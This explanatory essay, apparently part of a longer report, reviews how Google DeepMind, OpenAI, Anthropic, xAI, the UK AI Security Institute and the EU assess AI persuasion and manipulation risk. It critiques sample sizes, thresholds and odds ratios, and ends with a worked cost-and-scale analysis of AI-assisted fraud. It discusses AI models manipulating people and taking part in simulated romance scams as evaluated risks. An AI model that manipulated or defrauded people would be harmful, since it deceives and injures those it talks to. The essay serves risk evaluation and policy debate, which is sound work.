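To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK; 421 talked to an AI and 189 saw flashcards. The company found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If half of the 421 people talked to each model and success rates were near 50%, the 95% interval on the difference would extend nearly 10 percentage points either way. Three new models in a row could each gain 4 points, 12 in total, without a test of that size detecting any of the gains. Comparing every new model with the same older model, as well as with its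 immediate predecessor, would make a gradual rise easier to detect.

Results also vary with the subject of the conversation. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for both that model and Gemini 3 Pro, and places both below the alert threshold. Yet in the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached an odds ratio of 4.8 on finance and no more than 1.4 on health. If the company sets its alert threshold as an odds ratio, whether a model crosses it could depend on the subject tested. The model card does not give the threshold's value, so outsiders can't check how close the models came.

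The latest assessment is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). According to thezvi, the company said in its summary that it could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. These cover several kinds of risk, including weapons and cyberattacks, so the statement alone is not a finding about manipulation. "Cannot rule out" is also weaker than "reached", but Google DeepMind applies safeguards in both cases. This is a good rule for persuasion research, where wide uncertainty intervals are common, because otherwise a developer could avoid safeguards by running a study too small to show anything.

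If a model reaches the manipulation level, the company recommends moderately strong protection against theft, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly enough for society to respond. That expectation seems more plausible for political persuasion than for fraud, where a victim may lose money within minutes.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and graded each from low to critical. A model reached the medium level for persuasion if its content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and the critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

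A human baseline fits the medium level well, since that level is a comparison with people. It couldn't show that a model had reached the critical level, which requires persuading almost anyone, because even a model that beat every expert might persuade only a third of its targets.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk.

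Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not say which ones persuasion failed.

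Severity is probably the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. If each fraud victim lost $10,000, losses of $200 billion would require 20 million victims. Political persuasion may also fail the last criterion, because its effects build up slowly and, in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, mostly faded within months.

Measurability is a weaker objection. Researchers can measure persuasion on thousands of people at a modest cost, which they can't do for biological weapons. Persuasion may also count as "net new", because OpenAI's test is whether an outcome was possible with older tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An AI that persuades as well as a professional for a few pence per conversation could qualify without exceeding human skill.

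Excluding persuasion is therefore defensible if the only concern is sudden catastrophe, but less so when persuasion is one step in a larger attack. OpenAI's framework partly covers such attacks under "Long-range Autonomy", a category for further research rather than close tracking. The category includes models that can carry out a long series of actions without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Comparing models with professional security testers would provide useful evidence about the persuasion step, though it couldn't show that a model can complete the rest of the attack.

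### Other developers and public bodies

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes manipulation among the model's potentially dangerous capabilities, alongside weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 because it considered the capability not yet well enough understood. The company's more recent test of Claude Opus 5 on simulated romance scams measures the model's safeguards. It checks whether the model would take part in a scam rather than how well it would do, so a human baseline has no obvious place in it.

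The UK's AI Security Institute has helped run some of the largest comparisons of AI with people, including those by Hackenburg and colleagues. The institute tests models and publishes research, so a finding that AI beats expert persuaders does not by itself trigger any restriction. Such a finding does give companies and regulators a result from outside the company that built the model.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, either across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Under the Code, developers set their own measurable levels of risk, so two companies could obtain the same result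 and reach different conclusions.

A human baseline from an online panel is reasonable evidence about large populations, as long as researchers test the model in several countries, but it is poor evidence about ministers or chief executives, who have advisers to consult and more reason to be suspicious. Studying these groups would require different targets, and probably different experts.

A shared benchmark would help companies apply their own rules. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may both consider what rival models can already do when deciding which safeguards to require. To judge this for persuasion, they need results for several companies' models from the same round, with the same participants and control, not odds ratios from separate studies.

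### Skill and scale

Some people argue that skill per conversation matters less than reach and cost. The number of extra people whom a campaign persuades is

number reached × (success rate with the persuader − success rate without).

Suppose a fraudster has £10,000. A professional who costs £10 per conversation can hold 1,000 conversations, and if they raise compliance by 10 percentage points, 100 extra people comply. An AI that costs 10p per conversation can hold 100,000, so even if it raises compliance by only 5 percentage points, 5,000 extra people comply, 50 times as many. On this view, a safety threshold set at expert skill would come far too late.

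Cheap conversations make skill more important, because any gain in skill is multiplied across more of them. Doubling the professional's effect would produce 100 more victims, while doubling the AI's would produce 5,000 more. Kowal and colleagues likewise warn that low-cost, persuasive models could allow personalised manipulation on a large scale.

The number of people the fraudster can reach is also limited. If only 20,000 people reply, the AI can talk to all of them for £2,000 and persuade 1,000. Spending the other £8,000 on more conversations gains little, so the main way to find more victims is to persuade a larger share of those who reply. This limit seems realistic, since Simon argues that winning people's attention is harder than persuading them.

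Skill can matter even more when a fraud has several stages. If each of five stages succeeds half the time, about 3% of targets get through all five. If greater skill raises the success rate at each stage to 60%, nearly 8% do, which is about two and a half times as many victims. An experiment with one request in one conversation would show only the increase from 50% to 60%.

Benchmarks should therefore record the cost of each conversation and the share of people who reply, as well as the success rate. A developer worried about mass fraud could then set a threshold for expected victims per £1,000 and lower it as conversations become cheaper. For a fraud aimed at one executive, skill would matter far more than cost.
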